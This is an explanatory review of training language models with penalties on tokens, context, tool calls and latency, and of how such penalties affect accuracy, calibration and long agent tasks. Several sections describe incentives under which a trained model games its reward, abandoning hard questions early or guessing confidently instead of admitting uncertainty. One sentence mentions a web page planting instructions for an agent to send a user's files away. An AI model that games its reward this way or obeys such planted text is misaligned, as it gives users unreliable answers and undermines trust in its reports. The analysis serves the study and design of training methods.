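# Economic regularisation of language models: what training for fewer tokens does to calibration, robustness and long tasks

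## Costs, rewards and the properties at risk

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and whoever runs the model pays for them. Reasoning models, which became standard after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and it can run to thousands of tokens. This working makes answers to hard questions more accurate, but it also makes answers to easy ones slow and expensive, so developers have started training models to do less of it. They add a penalty for computation (tokens, context, steps or time) to the training objective. "Economic regularisation" is a descriptive label for this practice, not an established term. In machine learning, regularisation means adding a term to the training objective to steer the model away from an unwanted kind of solution, here an expensive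 one.

In an early example, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), an open reasoning model with seven billion parameters was further trained on about 3,200 mathematics problems, with a reward that favoured short correct answers. The training lasted 100 rounds and took roughly 20 hours on eight processors. Afterwards the model used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, a test of grade-school problems, and was about as accurate as before. On the harder MATH test, its average response fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page, while a retrained model used only a few tokens.

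That looks worthwhile, and for grade-school arithmetic it probably is. Many of the tokens that training removed were repetition, but some may have been checks. Such checks almost never change the answer to an easy problem, but they matter when the question is misleading, when the model ought to say it is unsure, or when an early slip in a long job spoils everything after it. Token counts cannot distinguish these checks from repetition. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that generates search queries, notes that a response may be short because the case was obvious or because the model guessed. The question is whether charges for computation damage calibration, robustness, safety behaviour or the ability to finish long tasks, and under what conditions developers can use them without that damage.

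### Learning from checkable answers

Length penalties are usually added during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces responses, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and code suit this because a program can check the result. In the usual scheme, which Raschka (2026) describes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, symbolic-algebra software compares the final answer with the known one, or a compiler and unit tests check the code. The response gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the chain of thought is not scored.

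In Arora and Zanette's experiment, one round of training went as follows.

1. The training program drew 32 problems and sampled eight responses to each from the current model.
2. It scored every response.
3. It compared each response with the other seven for the same problem.
4. It adjusted the model's parameters so that responses with above-average scores became more probable and those with below-average scores less so.

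The comparison in the third step yields a number called the advantage. The most widely used version comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a method named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its group-relative advantage is

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Suppose six of eight responses are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Arora and Zanette used a similar formula, which subtracts the average of the other seven rewards and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

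GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A useful check therefore gets the same credit as an unnecessary remark in the same response. Training can separate the two only statistically, over many responses that contain one or the other.

Under a plain 1-or-0 reward, a correct answer gets the same score whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) attributes the growth of long chains of thought to this. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a correct response of 1,000 tokens gets 0.9 and a correct response of 3,000 tokens gets 0.7. The short response is now above average and the long one below, so training favours brevity even on problems where every response is correct.

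### Four things to charge for

Output tokens, the ones the model writes, are the obvious ones to penalise, and most research on reasoning models does so. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites commercial price lists in which an output token costs five to six times as much as a fresh input token. For a model that answers a single question, penalising output tokens covers most of the relevant cost.

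An agent, by contrast, is a model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search or a test program, then selects its next action based on the result. Its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next token, includes earlier turns and tool results. The software around the model resends that whole history on every turn. For example, an agent might add 2,000 tokens to its context on each of 30 turns.

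| Turn | Context on that turn | Total read since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 420,000 |
| 30 | 60,000 | 930,000 |

The final context is 60,000 tokens, but the model has read 930,000 in total because it rereads the context on every turn. That total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, and a token that enters on turn 2 is read far more times than one that enters on turn 29.

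Providers soften this with caching. They store the processed form of text the model has already read and charge less for using it again. Yang and colleagues write the cost of a run as

*cost = U + cC + pO*

where *U* counts fresh input tokens, *C* cached input tokens and *O* output tokens, and *c* and *p* are the prices of cached input and output relative to fresh input. The price lists they cite set *c* between 0.025 and 0.1. In the example, 60,000 of the tokens are fresh and 870,000 cached. At *c* = 0.1 the reading costs as much as 147,000 fresh tokens, and at 0.025 about 82,000. That is a large discount, but re-reading remains a substantial part of the bill. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, studied eight models on software repair tasks and found that input drove the cost even with caching. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading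 Is Not Free*, logged ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code: 94.8% of all tokens were cached re-reads, about 260 for each token the model wrote. One engineer's habits prove little about anyone else's, but a penalty on output length would have touched well under 1% of those tokens directly.

Context size also has two measures, which people mix up. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) distinguishes the peak, meaning the largest single prompt, from the cumulative total over all calls. Capping the peak does not limit the total. With a cap of 20,000 tokens per prompt, the agent above would read 510,000 tokens over 30 turns. If losing old information made it need 60 turns, it would read 1.11 million, more than with no cap.

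A third option is to penalise steps and tool calls. Each call may carry a fee, and each adds a turn in which the model must process the history again. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only to calls beyond a budget. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

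Users notice waiting time, which follows token count only loosely. *RelAgent* (2026) timed three models in the same data-analysis agent. GPT-5.2 took in about 22,000 input tokens per run, roughly three times as many as the others, and finished first, in 35 minutes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 45 minutes, and Qwen3-32B, which wrote long chains of thought on two local processors, took 98. GPT-5.2 was also the most expensive, at about $1.57 a run against $0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *MemoBrain* (2026), a second process organises an agent's memory in the background and adds no delay as long as it takes less time than the reasoning. Zhu and Li (2025) observe in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* that most research on shorter reasoning leaves out delay because it depends so heavily on hardware, even though they consider reducing it the goal that matters in practice.

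Reducing one cost can raise another. Yang and colleagues shortened coding agents' prompts by hiding all but the latest ten tool results. With no cache discount, this saved 19–25% for two models. When cached tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones, the same change made runs 116% and 87% more expensive, mainly because each edit to the history makes the provider reprocess everything after it. A developer who penalises prompt length during training may therefore be teaching a model to work in a way that costs more.

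### A price, a limit and an instruction

Whatever the developer charges for, the objective has the same general form:

*reward = quality − price × cost*

Quality is the score for the result, often either 1 or 0. Cost is a count of tokens, calls or seconds. The price is how much quality the developer will give up to save one unit of cost. Real designs depart from the formula in important ways. Arora and Zanette, for instance, penalise length only when the answer is right, which is called correctness gating. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* reduces a reward more the later it arrives, which amounts to a small penalty per token.

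For comparison, Arora and Zanette tried a hard limit, which stopped generation at a fixed number of tokens, between 8,000 and 32,000, and gave unfinished responses a score of zero. An 8,000-token limit treats responses of 400 and 7,900 tokens alike, whereas a per-token penalty applies to every token, even on questions the model would have finished well within any limit. The penalty still allows a long response if the reward for the result outweighs it, while a limit cuts the response off even when the model is one line from the answer.

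Developers also combine length penalties with fixed limits. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large training run that used a penalty proportional to response length and a limit set by the requested level of effort. A response that reached the limit was cut off and received no reward for correctness. *LACONIC* (2026) describes an intermediate method, which sets a target for average length and adjusts the penalty during training until the model meets it.

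An instruction such as "answer briefly" doesn't change the model's parameters, so the old behaviour returns when the instruction is removed. The instruction may also fail, since Zhu and Li point to studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning when prompted to go straight to the answer. A token penalty in training is harder to undo because it changes the parameters, and the model can remain brief even for a user who would gladly pay for more reasoning. An experiment that shortens reasoning with a prompt therefore cannot establish what happens when training shortens it.

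### Calibration, robustness and long tasks

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch across a whole test. The tester groups answers with similar confidence, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is zero, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 10 percentage points.

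A low ECE is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help a user decide which answers to double-check. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

A model is robust if it still behaves well on inputs unlike those in training, including misleading or hostile ones. Examples are a word problem with an irrelevant number, a question that rests on a false premise, and a web page with hidden instructions for the agent to send its user's files elsewhere. Testers usually measure robustness by how much the model's performance drops when they alter ordinary inputs. Safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, overlaps with robustness because people who want harmful help tend to disguise the request.

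A long-horizon task takes many dependent steps, usually with tools, before anyone can judge success. The standard example is fixing a bug in a large program. Bai and colleagues divided one model's repair runs into phases and found that it spent about 30% of its turns exploring the code, 34% on the fix and 17% checking it. Small losses compound over a long task. If each of 50 steps succeeds 98% of the time and no mistake can be repaired, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 22%. Real agents recover from some errors, so the true effect is likely to be smaller, but a one-point loss that looks trivial on a single-question test can still matter on a long task.

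Still, not every token an agent uses is useful. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on the same task and found that accuracy peaked at intermediate cost. In the expensive runs, the models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files far more often. A charge that removed only this kind of waste would do no harm and might help.

Accuracy on mathematics tests, the usual evidence that shortening responses is safe, doesn't measure calibration, robustness or performance on long tasks. Because only the final answer is scored, a right answer counts the same whether the model was 55% or 99% sure of it, and a wrong answer counts the same with or without a warning. The test problems are well posed and usually resemble the training problems. Arora and Zanette, for example, trained and tested on competition and school mathematics. Each problem also takes a single response, so the model never has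 to call tools or deal with the consequences of an earlier decision. In the work that Zhu and Li survey, accuracy and token count are the two main measures, and mathematics and code are the usual subjects. Two models with identical scores could therefore differ widely in all three properties.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use theory to work out which behaviour a given token penalty rewards, for example whether guessing quickly ever earns a higher reward than thinking, but not to predict how far a real model will move towards that behaviour. They can measure this in training experiments by keeping the starting model and data fixed, varying the penalty and attributing the difference in results to it. These experiments come closest to showing cause, but the published ones tend to use small models and mathematics problems.

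Tests of finished models cover a wider range of behaviour, including refusals, false statements and performance in other languages. However, a model trained to use fewer tokens often differs from its original in training data or method as well as in output length, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a change in behaviour. Studies that vary reasoning length at run time avoid this problem by using the same model throughout. They can show how extra reasoning affects calibration or accuracy, but not what a model learns when training penalises it.

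Agent studies limit steps, time or context and count how many tasks the agents finish. They are the most direct evidence on long tasks, but again most of the limits apply at run time. Reports from deployed systems cover real users and much larger models, but the companies seldom keep a comparison group, and they choose what to publish.

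## What a charge for tokens should do in theory

Suppose that the longer a model reasons about a question, the more likely it is to get the answer right, with large gains at first and smaller ones later, until more reasoning adds almost nothing. Write *L* for the number of tokens of reasoning and *A(L)* for the chance of a right answer at that length. If the developer charges a fixed price per token, λ (the Greek letter lambda), training favours the length with the largest value of

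*reward = A(L) − λL*

That length is where the slope of the accuracy curve equals λ. Each additional token raises accuracy by the slope at that point and subtracts λ from the reward, so more reasoning raises the reward while the slope is above λ and lowers it once the slope is below λ. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) derive this condition in *Not All Tokens Matter* and point out that any λ above zero makes the best policy stop before accuracy peaks, because the peak comes only where the slope has fallen to zero. Better training would not recover the lost accuracy, because a model that gives it up earns a higher reward.

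*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) interprets λ as the minimum increase in accuracy that justifies generating one more token. If λ is 0.00009, for example, another 1,000 tokens are worth generating only if they raise accuracy by at least nine percentage points. That value is high but not absurd. The paper's own experiments on mathematics problems used values from 0.000001 to 0.0002.

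### An easy question and a hard one

Take two questions on which the model can reach at most 90% accuracy, however long it reasons:

*easy question: A(L) = 0.9 × (1 − exp(−L/1,000))*

*hard question: A(L) = 0.9 × (1 − exp(−L/10,000))*

The hard question needs ten times as many tokens as the easy one for the same accuracy. The slope of the easy curve is 0.0009 × exp(−L/1,000), which falls to the charge of 0.00009 per token when the exponential term reaches 0.1, at about 2,300 tokens, where accuracy is 81%. The hard curve starts at that slope and flattens from there, so no token adds enough accuracy to offset its charge. The best policy on the hard question is therefore not to reason at all, and in this example a model that doesn't reason is never right.

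| Price per token | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 2,300 tokens, 81% right | no reasoning, 0% right |
| 0.000045 | 3,000 tokens, 86% right | 6,900 tokens, 45% right |
| 0.000009 | 4,600 tokens, 89% right | 23,000 tokens, 81% right |

The charge that lowers accuracy on the easy question by nine points wipes out accuracy on the hard one. On a test with mostly easy questions, a developer would see a large saving in tokens and a modest loss of accuracy. Restoring accuracy on the hard question to 81% requires cutting the charge by nine-tenths, and the model then uses twice as many tokens on the easy question to gain eight points. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty, in which a fixed coefficient suppresses reasoning that hard problems need but is too weak to remove repetition on easy ones.

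DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets users choose an effort setting between 1 and 100 for its model. During training, the penalty per token fell exponentially as the setting rose. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), justifies this schedule with the same stopping condition and curve shape as in the worked example. Under those assumptions, equal increases in effort add equal numbers of tokens to a given question, and they add more to questions where accuracy rises slowly. In the example, each halving of the penalty adds about 690 tokens to the easy question and 6,900 to the hard one.

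DeepSeek's results fit the prediction that accuracy falls most on hard questions. Lowering the effort setting from 100 to 25 cut accuracy from 65.6% to 25.3% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the model was already close to its ceiling. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* presents the derivation as an approximation, partly because the effort instruction can itself change how the model reasons.

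### Charging only for correct answers

Correctness gating changes the sums. In its simplest form, a wrong answer gets zero and a right one gets 1 − λL, so the expected reward is

*reward = A(L) × (1 − λL)*

At the original price of 0.00009, the best policy on the hard question is now to reason for about 4,860 tokens, which gives the right answer about 35% of the time, well below the 90% the model could reach.

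Gating helps because the charge applies only when the model succeeds. At the start the model is almost always wrong, so an extra token almost never costs anything, and some reasoning is always worthwhile. As accuracy rises, the model pays more often. A right answer is also worth less the longer it took: at 4,860 tokens it earns 0.56 instead of 1, so there is less to gain from making a right answer more likely. The best length is where these effects balance:

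*slope × (1 − λL) = λ × A(L)*

Gating makes almost no difference on the easy question. The model stops at about 2,290 tokens instead of 2,300 and is still right 81% of the time, because it succeeds often enough to incur most of the charge anyway.

A charge proportional to length can also make a long correct solution score below a wrong answer. At 0.00009 per token, a correct response of about 11,100 tokens earns nothing, the same as a wrong one. A correct response of 23,000 tokens earns about −1.07, so training would make that solution less likely and wrong answers more likely. Peng and colleagues also warn that a fixed penalty can outweigh the reward for being right when a problem needs a long chain of thought.

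Peng and colleagues also object to the way training compares responses. Suppose two of eight responses are right and each took 4,000 tokens. The six wrong ones score zero with no length penalty, so each right response is in effect compared with a baseline of 1,000 tokens. At 0.00009 per token, its reward is 0.48 above the group average, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. They call this an exaggerated penalty on correct responses, which is only partly fair. Two correct responses that differ by 1,000 tokens still differ in reward by 0.09, however many wrong ones are in the group. The lead of right answers over wrong ones does shrink, but that is because gating applies the penalty only to right answers. An ungated penalty on eight responses of 4,000 tokens each would leave the right ones 0.75 above the group average.

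Gating also needs answers that are either right or wrong. For tasks with a graded score, such as how helpful a reply is, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the score by a factor that falls with length, so a response that scores zero gains nothing from being short. They argue that subtracting a penalty lets the model raise its reward by making its answers extremely short, even if they get worse. In their experiments, subtraction led to rapid shortening and worse task scores at every penalty strength, while multiplication did not.

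### Judging length against other responses

Since no single price suits every question, several methods compare a response with other responses to the same question. *ERR+* (2026) gives the rationale: harder prompts naturally draw longer responses, so the average length in a group indicates difficulty without anyone having to label it. Arora and Zanette use

*reward = accuracy × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))*

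where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number *z* measures how far a response's length is from the average correct response to that question, in standard deviations. The sigmoid is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, a correct response earns at least 0.6 however long it is, so long solutions can no longer score below wrong answers. The margin depends on α, though. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested values up to 1.0, at which an unusually long correct response earns almost nothing.

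The weakness is that *z* discards the actual number of tokens. If two responses in a group are correct, the shorter is always one standard deviation below their average length and the longer is one above. With α = 0.4, the shorter gets a reward of about 0.89 and the longer about 0.71, whether they differ by 10 tokens or by 9,000. The longer response can therefore lose as much reward for 10 useful extra tokens as for 9,000 useless ones. Its loss per extra token is about 0.018 when the difference is 10 tokens and about 0.00002 when it is 9,000, roughly 900 times less.

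With more correct responses in the group, the charge for an extra token near the average length is α ÷ (4 × standard deviation). For α = 0.4, that is 0.0001 when the standard deviation is 1,000 tokens and 0.00001 when it is 10,000. If lengths vary more on hard questions, this is the adjustment that the worked example called for, which is a good argument for the method. But as training makes the responses more alike, the charge per token rises. At a standard deviation of 50 tokens it is 0.002, more than 20 times the charge that eliminated reasoning on the hard question. The total charge stays below 0.4, but a response that is a little shorter than the rest of the group is always charged less.

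Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*. They compare responses of 300 to 600 tokens with responses of 7,000 to 10,000. Standardising the lengths gives both groups the same spread, so the penalty separates the long responses as sharply as the short ones, even when a difficult problem justifies their length. Their alternative gives a correct response a reward of 1 + α/√L, where L is its length, so length matters a lot among short responses and hardly at all among long ones.

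That formula has its own flaw. With α = 4, as in one of their illustrations, a correct response of 16 tokens earns 2 and one of 400 tokens earns 1.2. A 16-token guess that is right 60% of the time would therefore earn as much on average as a 400-token response that is always right.

GRPO adds another distortion when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels out α. In a group of two correct responses, rewards of 0.89 and 0.71 become advantages of +1 and −1. If the developer cuts α from 0.4 to 0.004, the rewards become 0.999 and 0.997, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. *APR* (2026) describes the same cancellation for a different length penalty. Arora and Zanette left out the division for this reason. When they put it back, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy fell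 sharply.

Groups in which every response is correct come mostly from easy questions, so here the pressure to be brief is strongest where the stopping condition predicts the least harm. This fits a result from Peng and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO and a simple length penalty. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, its responses shrank from about 1,700 tokens to 420 and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a much harder test, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%, although reinforcement learning without a penalty reached 25.0%. The cancelled coefficient may plausibly explain the loss on easy problems, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

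### Giving up early

If the developer charges for failures as well, a model can gain by abandoning a question. Suppose it has used 5,000 tokens on a hard problem and would need another 5,000 to finish. At a charge of 0.00009 per token on every response, the extra tokens lower its reward by 0.45, so continuing raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 45%. With correctness gating, giving up earns zero and a right answer after 10,000 tokens earns 0.1, so any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile.

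In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) train one model to steer the reasoning of another within a token budget. If the reward merely subtracts a penalty for going over budget, the steering model can avoid the penalty by stopping on unsolved questions, which they describe as a perverse incentive. They changed the reward to penalise early wrong answers too.

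The effect is worst on questions the model never solves. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, and four stopped at 1,000 tokens and four at 10,000. With gating, all eight get zero reward and the model learns nothing from the question. With a charge on every response, the short failures receive −0.09 and the long ones −0.9. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the short responses had been right and the long ones wrong. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a penalty the developer subtracts from the reward affects the advantage even when the task rewards barely distinguish the responses. Training would then shorten the model's attempts at problems it has not yet solved.

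A model that gives up on a problem still has to write something. Writing "I don't know" gets no reward, while a guess of the same length is occasionally right, so the reward also favours confident guessing.

There is still a reason to penalise wrong answers for length. Liu and colleagues note that hard questions the model cannot solve often produce needlessly long responses, and gating exempts those responses from the penalty. Some designs therefore penalise only the longer wrong answers. The formula for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, deducts nothing from those in the shorter half of the group's length range and progressively more from longer ones. *ERR+* also deducts from wrong answers that are longer than average. When Li and colleagues tried the Kimi formula, training collapsed, which they attribute to the lack of gating.

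DeepSeek's length deduction doesn't depend on correctness either, but it has a cap, and a cap can change the best policy. If the deduction in the ungated worked example is capped at 0.4 and the rate per token stays the same, it stops growing at about 4,400 tokens. The best policy on the easy question is still to stop at 2,300 tokens, but on the hard question it is now to reason for as long as reasoning helps, which earns close to 0.5.

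However, the reward on the hard question first falls to about −0.08, at 4,400 tokens, before it rises. A model that already gives short answers to hard questions could get stuck doing so, because each small increase in length lowers its reward.

### Where the simple theory may fail

The worked example assumes a smooth curve that rises steeply from the first token. *DART* (2025) instead found an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy stays low for a while, climbs quickly and then levels off. This shape makes the effect of a charge more abrupt. Suppose accuracy is zero for the first 5,000 tokens, rises steadily to 90% at 10,000, and then stays there. At a charge of 0.00008 per token, using 10,000 tokens gives an expected reward of 0.9 for a total charge of 0.8, so it is worthwhile. At 0.0001 per token, the total charge is 1.0, and the best policy is not to start. Raising the charge by a quarter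 therefore takes accuracy from 90% to zero, and an accuracy in between is never optimal, whatever the charge. A developer who raised the charge in small steps could see little harm for some time and then lose accuracy on a whole class of questions.

On such a curve, a model that considers only the next token stops immediately, since early tokens bring no gain. Ehab and colleagues avoid this by treating reasoning as a series of decisions. After each paragraph, their rule compares the chance that an answer given now would be right with the expected reward from continuing minus the charge for the further tokens. The best decision can differ between two unfinished chains of thought with the same chance of a right answer now, because only one has a promising way to continue. Ehab and colleagues prove that a rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence can do arbitrarily worse than theirs, even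 if the confidence is perfectly accurate.

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested an agent that had to pick the correct software function and fill in its inputs. Its accuracy was 45% higher, in relative terms, with 32 tokens of reasoning than with none, but with 256 tokens it was lower than with none. If a model reasons past the length at which its accuracy peaks, a small charge for tokens can improve its accuracy.

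The theory also assumes an ideal learner, one that finds the highest-scoring policy. Arora and Zanette make a stronger version of this assumption and reach the opposite conclusion about gating, that it does not reduce accuracy. Their proof assumes that the model can write at least one correct response to every question and can assign any probability to any response. The highest-scoring model then always gives the shortest correct response.

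The proof is sound, but it assumes that the model can find the answer without any working, which removes the trade-off. If a bare answer counts as a response, this model would do best by memorising the answers to the training questions, which would not help it with new ones. Arora and Zanette call the setting highly simplified.

In practice, training can fail to find the policy that scores best on its own objective. Ehab and colleagues kept the reasoning model fixed and trained a small add-on to decide when it should stop. When the token penalty was low, the add-on got stuck almost always continuing to the end, although stopping earlier would have scored higher on the training objective. They had to start with a higher penalty and lower it in stages. A mild penalty may therefore shorten reasoning less than the stopping condition predicts, and the result can depend on the order in which the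 developer applies different penalties.

The main counterargument is that real models waste tokens, so a penalty can remove the waste before it removes anything useful. On the easy question in the worked example, if the model starts at 6,000 tokens, cutting it to 4,600 lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Cutting it further to 2,300 lowers accuracy by another eight points.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) gives some direct evidence of waste. It cut off finished chains of thought and made the model answer from what remained. Keeping the first three-quarters saved about 25% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, and even corrected some wrong answers. With only the first quarter, the model still got nearly half of the originally correct answers right.

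But a charge for tokens doesn't necessarily remove the waste first. Ehab and colleagues added their stopping rule to a model already trained with a heavy length penalty and found that it still wrote tokens it didn't need. Because GRPO scores each response as a whole, it can discourage useful checks along with the repetition around them. A model trained to write less may therefore have lost some useful reasoning and kept some waste. The only way to find out is to measure its accuracy on both hard and easy questions.

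## Training experiments on accuracy and reasoning length

Arora and Zanette tested length penalties on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. DeepSeek had made both by training small models to imitate R1, its much larger reasoning model. Many later experiments start from the same two models, which are called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, or R1-Distill for short. Arora and Zanette trained each model in five separate runs on the same problems, with penalty strengths (α) of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

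At α = 0.2, the larger model's average response on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2%. The exam has only 30 problems and the model answered each one ten times, so the loss is about six responses out of 300 and could be chance. At α = 0.4, responses shortened very quickly and accuracy fell more than at any other setting. Arora and Zanette suspect the model couldn't adapt to such a rapid change.

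The run with α = 0, which used reinforcement learning without a length penalty, is the baseline for interpreting the others. It shortened responses on MATH and AIME, perhaps because R1-Distill had never had any reinforcement learning before. Compared with this baseline, the model trained with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 22% fewer on AIME, so it kept most of its working on the hard problems. On the training problems, accuracy ended about where it started under the strongest penalty and higher under weaker ones. Researchers can therefore truthfully report that accuracy held steady even though the penalty prevented an improvement that the same training would otherwise have produced. Peng and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME show the same pattern.

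### Accuracy peaks at a middle length

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, by Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, extends the comparison to more penalties and models. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B with two objectives that ignore length and three that favour short responses:

- Arora and Zanette's reward
- ALP, a charge per token that rises with the share of right answers the model gives to that problem
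- DRPO, which gives shorter correct responses more weight in training

They varied the strength of each penalty to produce a family of models that differ mainly in how much they write. They then compared training with ALP to training without a penalty on two models from Alibaba: Qwen3-1.7B, which already reasons, and Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained on text. They also ran separate experiments with R1-Distill-1.5B on programming problems. Within each setting, every run lasted the same number of steps.

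Among the versions of R1-Distill-1.5B, one with medium-length responses was the most accurate on all four mathematics tests, and also on the programming tests. A penalty helped Qwen3-4B-Base most on the 2024 AIME, where the best penalised version got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens for the unpenalised version.

The other results are less favourable to penalties. Qwen3-1.7B without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed its best penalised version. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. A developer who tuned the penalty for Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 exam would probably have lost accuracy on the 2025 one. This fits the stopping condition, under which the same penalty does more harm on harder questions.

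In experiments with R1-Distill-1.5B, Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the peak. The heavily penalised models still did worse when every run had the same computing time instead of the same number of steps. The models with the longest responses still did worse when the response limit rose from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the limit didn't explain their worse results.

Another method was meant to shorten the model's output by sampling 16 responses to a problem and training only on the eight shortest. Responses instead grew longer than with no penalty, especially late in training. Nohara and colleagues suspect that the method discards long wrong responses along with long right ones, so training never discourages the wrong ones. This supports the concern that a length penalty limited to correct answers does not discourage long wrong ones.

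In the first version of the work, from February 2026, penalties that shortened Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses lowered its accuracy and never raised it. The June version, described here, leaves that model out of the main results and uses a larger base model, which gained accuracy on one exam, so the earlier finding doesn't hold for base models in general. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was also hard to train. Its responses to a single problem varied far more in length than R1-Distill's did, and two of the five objectives were unstable on it.

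### The most common answer and the scatter around it

Accuracy can fall with length because a model's most common answer, the mode, is wrong on more problems, or because more of its attempts differ from the mode. Nohara and colleagues separate these two causes by sampling many responses to each problem. If the correct answer is 204 and a model gives 204 in six of ten attempts and other numbers in the rest, the mode is right, but a user who asks once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the mode is right. Mode leakage measures dispersion as the average share of attempts that give any other answer.

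Mode accuracy, the share of problems on which the most common answer is right, is low when responses are very short. On R1-Distill-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, attempts at the same problem also disagree with one another, since the model hasn't reasoned long enough to reach a consistent answer. Mode accuracy rises as responses get longer. But past a certain length, the attempts begin to disagree again, and a single response becomes less reliable even while mode accuracy continues to improve.

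Suppose a model with medium-length responses has a correct most common answer on 60 of 100 problems, and 90% of its attempts match its most common answer. Ignoring correct answers that differ from the most common one, a single response is right 54% of the time. If a version with longer responses has a correct most common answer on 70 problems, but only 70% of its attempts match its most common answer, a single response is right 49% of the time.

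The medium-length model is better for someone who reads a single response, while the longer one is better for a system that samples many responses and takes a majority vote. A length penalty can therefore improve results for the first use and worsen them for the second, and a test that scores single responses would show only the improvement.

### A collapse and a recovery

Two other experiments led to opposite conclusions about length penalties. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a penalty on a small Llama model to compare it with their own method, which replaces some of the written reasoning with internal vectors. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the crudest penalty, giving zero reward to any response over a cut-off length, and improved the rest of the training procedure.

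| | Xie and colleagues | Liu, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.2-1B, trained on worked grade-school problems | R1-Distill-7B |
| Penalty | 0.005 per token, on right and wrong answers | no reward beyond 4,000 tokens |
| Training steps | 50 | 450 |
| Average response | 78 to 29 tokens on GSM8K | 7,747 to 2,405 tokens over five tests |
| Accuracy | 53.9% to 35.6% on GSM8K | 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024; 93.6% to 94.2% on MATH |

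The Llama model collapsed even though training succeeded in raising its score on the training objective. On GSM8K, its average reward rose from about 0.15 (accuracy of 0.539 minus a penalty of 0.392 for 78.4 tokens) to about 0.21 after 50 steps (0.356 minus 0.147). Xie and colleagues also trained a version that answers with no working. It got 21.2% right, which would also give a reward of about 0.21. With this penalty, skipping the working was rewarded about as well as doing a little of it and better than doing all of it, so a better training procedure would only have reached the bad result sooner.

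The losses were largest on hard problems, as the theory predicts. The model lost 14% of its right answers on MultiArith, 34% on GSM8K, and 47% on GSM-Hard, a more difficult set. Its accuracy had started at 97.8% on MultiArith and 15.3% on GSM-Hard.

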